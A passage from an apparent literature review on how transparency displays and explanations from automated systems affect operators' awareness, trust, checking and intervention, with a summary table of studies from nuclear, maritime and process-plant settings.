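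The navigators were only asked to interpret the system. The experiment is therefore good evidence that trained people can learn more about an autonomous system from a fuller display, but it did not test whether they would stop the system in time. The next step would be to introduce errors into the system's reasoning and let the navigators take control of the ship.

### The wider evidence on transparency

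Most transparency experiments have used people without this kind of training. Van de Merwe and colleagues searched publications from 2000 to January 2021, screened 1,575 papers and found 17 experiments that met their criteria. Nine were military. Twelve used participants who were not experts in the job, usually students or local residents, and samples ranged from 10 to 176 people. Four used participants classed as experts, who were car drivers in two experiments, nuclear operators in one and airline pilots in another.

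The results depended partly on the participants' role. In six experiments, people responded to proposals from software, such as plans for defending a base with uncrewed vehicles. In three of them, people accepted more of the right proposals and rejected more of the wrong ones when they had more information. Some people made decisions faster, others took longer, and in one experiment decision times did not change.

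In five experiments, people supervised automation and intervened when necessary, which is closest to the operator's job. Their results leaned towards better performance without heavier workload, but this group includes the nuclear studies, with the contradictory result from 2009. Participants in the remaining six experiments only watched. They had almost nothing to do, so those experiments provide little evidence about performance.

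Nine of the 17 experiments measured awareness. Some found an improvement and others no effect, but none found a decline. In one experiment, people supervised a robot that announced what it saw and did. When the robot also gave the purpose of a move ("in order to avoid a collision"), neither their awareness nor their performance improved. They rated the work as more physically demanding, probably because they had more text to read.

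All the experiments compared less information with more, so an improvement could come partly from having more information to look at. Van de Merwe and colleagues could not pool the results into an average effect because some papers reported full statistics and others almost none. Their cautiously positive conclusion is based on the direction of the findings and does not estimate the size of the effect.

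### Evidence for the transparency levels

Eight of the 17 experiments based their displays on the SAT model, which sorts information into what an agent is doing (level 1), why (level 2) and what it expects to happen (level 3). If the model predicts performance, people should do better as each level is added. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe checked this prediction against the published tests and found weak support for it.

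Performance sometimes improved, but not consistently from one level to the next. An operator's performance might improve at level 2 and then drop at level 3, which the model doesn't predict. Effects on workload were mostly small and not statistically significant. Effects on trust were stronger, though some appeared only in particular blocks of an experiment.

The evidence on awareness is the weakest, although the model's structure comes from a theory of awareness. Three of the experiments reported no awareness results, a fourth found no effect, and a fifth supported some of the predictions. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe call the fifth experiment's effects small but report them as η² values of 0.6 to 0.7. η² is the share of the variation in scores that a factor accounts for, so 0.6 would be very large. The decimal point is probably in the wrong place. A value of 0.06 would usually count as medium,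 and 0.006 as very small.

They also note that the tests would be more informative with a baseline condition that had no transparency. Without one, researchers can tell whether level 3 works better than level 1, but not whether either works better than an ordinary display. The model is still a convenient checklist of what a display might include, but the evidence doesn't justify choosing level 3 for a control room just because it is the highest level.

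### When people follow advice more often

Experiments with decision aids show that explanations can improve average results without improving judgement. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) used a simplified ship simulation in which an imperfect aid recommended how to avoid collisions. In one experiment, some participants learned beforehand which features of the situation the aid used. These participants followed its advice more often and performed better.

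That improvement could have come from knowing when to trust the aid or just from trusting it more. Suppose each problem has two possible answers, the aid is right 80% of the time, and people accept its advice equally often whether it is right or wrong. If they start accepting 80% of its advice instead of 60%, their accuracy rises from 56% to 68%, even though they are no better at spotting bad advice.

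This is the wrong kind of gain for plant operators, because an explanation that encouraged them to leave the controller alone would appear to work well in normal operation but fail during the rare faults when they need to intervene.

In a second experiment, Pharmer and colleagues displayed the aid's confidence beside each recommendation and found no benefit. Participants followed the aid less on harder problems. The researchers had expected the opposite, since people might want more help with difficult problems. They attribute the drop to the aid's lower reliability on those problems and the resulting loss of trust. But trust and compliance were only weakly related in both experiments, so a trust questionnaire would have been a poor substitute for observing what participants did.

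The two experiments differed in both what information people got and when they got it. An operator who learns in training which readings a controller uses has time to think about it, whereas one who is shown a confidence figure has to read it along with everything else on the screen. This is a reason to compare a short lesson about the controller with a live explanation. The lesson is cheaper and can't distract anyone during a plant upset.

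Other work on automated advice has found more benefit from live information. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) examined decision aids for controlling uncrewed vehicles, and whether people should choose how much the aid reveals. Greater transparency made people more accurate in their use of the aid, but letting them choose the level brought no further gain. Plant managers may still want collapsible explanations to save screen space, but they shouldn't assume that operators will open the right ones.

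The literature summary in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* reports that transparency typically improves decisions, but it also cites studies that found no benefit and some in which people became less accurate because they agreed with the automation too readily. Most studies found that transparency shortened decision time or left it unchanged, whereas the navigators took longer to understand the system's plans.

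Faster decisions can be a warning sign. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (2023), people given more transparent advice decided faster and checked the automation less, but their accuracy did not improve. The paper counts the faster decisions and reduced checking as benefits. However, people checked more on high-risk missions and rejected more of the wrong advice, which suggests that the checks were worthwhile.

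Whether operators do better by checking less depends on which checks they drop. Suppose a controller makes 100 moves, five of them wrong, and a check always reveals an error. An operator who checks 60 moves at random will catch three errors on average, and one who checks 40 at random will catch two. If a check takes 30 seconds, the second operator saves ten minutes but misses one more error on average. With an explanation that points to the doubtful moves, an operator could catch all five errors in 40 checks.

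### Where knowledge and intervention were measured

Most studies that gave plant operators or trainees AI explanations or advice measured only some of the steps from knowledge to intervention. The table lists them alongside the experiments on older automation. A dash means the study reported no result of that kind.

| Study | Participants | What varied or was shown | Knowledge or awareness | Intervention or performance |
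|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skraaning and Jamieson, local automation | Licensed nuclear crews | Activity of local automation | Self-rated awareness rose when messages gave causes | Faster responses, more deviations detected |
| Skraaning and Jamieson, plant-wide automation | Licensed nuclear crews | Extra displays of automated procedures | No difference | No clear benefit, fewer deviations detected |
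| Jamieson | Professional petrochemical operators | Displays of the process | Better diagnosis when task information was included | Faster trials, fewer control actions |
| Le Blanc and colleagues | 16 laboratory employees | Level of automation, no explanations | Very small differences | More automation, worse control after faults |
| van de Merwe and colleagues, navigators | 34 ship navigators | The system's plans, reasons and inputs | Better awareness, slower comprehension | – |
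| Pharmer and colleagues | Users of a simplified ship simulation | How the aid works, or its confidence | – | Better with prior instructions, no gain from confidence figures |
| Tatasciore and colleagues | People using advice on uncrewed vehicles | More transparent advice | – | More accurate use of advice |
| Swedish mining and pulp study | 14 control room operators | AI forecasts with explanations | Use of explanations observed, accuracy not scored | – |
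| LEAG study | Five power plant operators | AI anomaly dashboard | Ratings only | – |
| Formaldehyde plant study | 92 volunteers, mostly students | A package of AI advice | Lower scores when questioned | Faster switch to manual in two of three faults |
| Air separation experiment | Two novice operators | Training method, no explanations | – | Earlier takeovers after simulator training |
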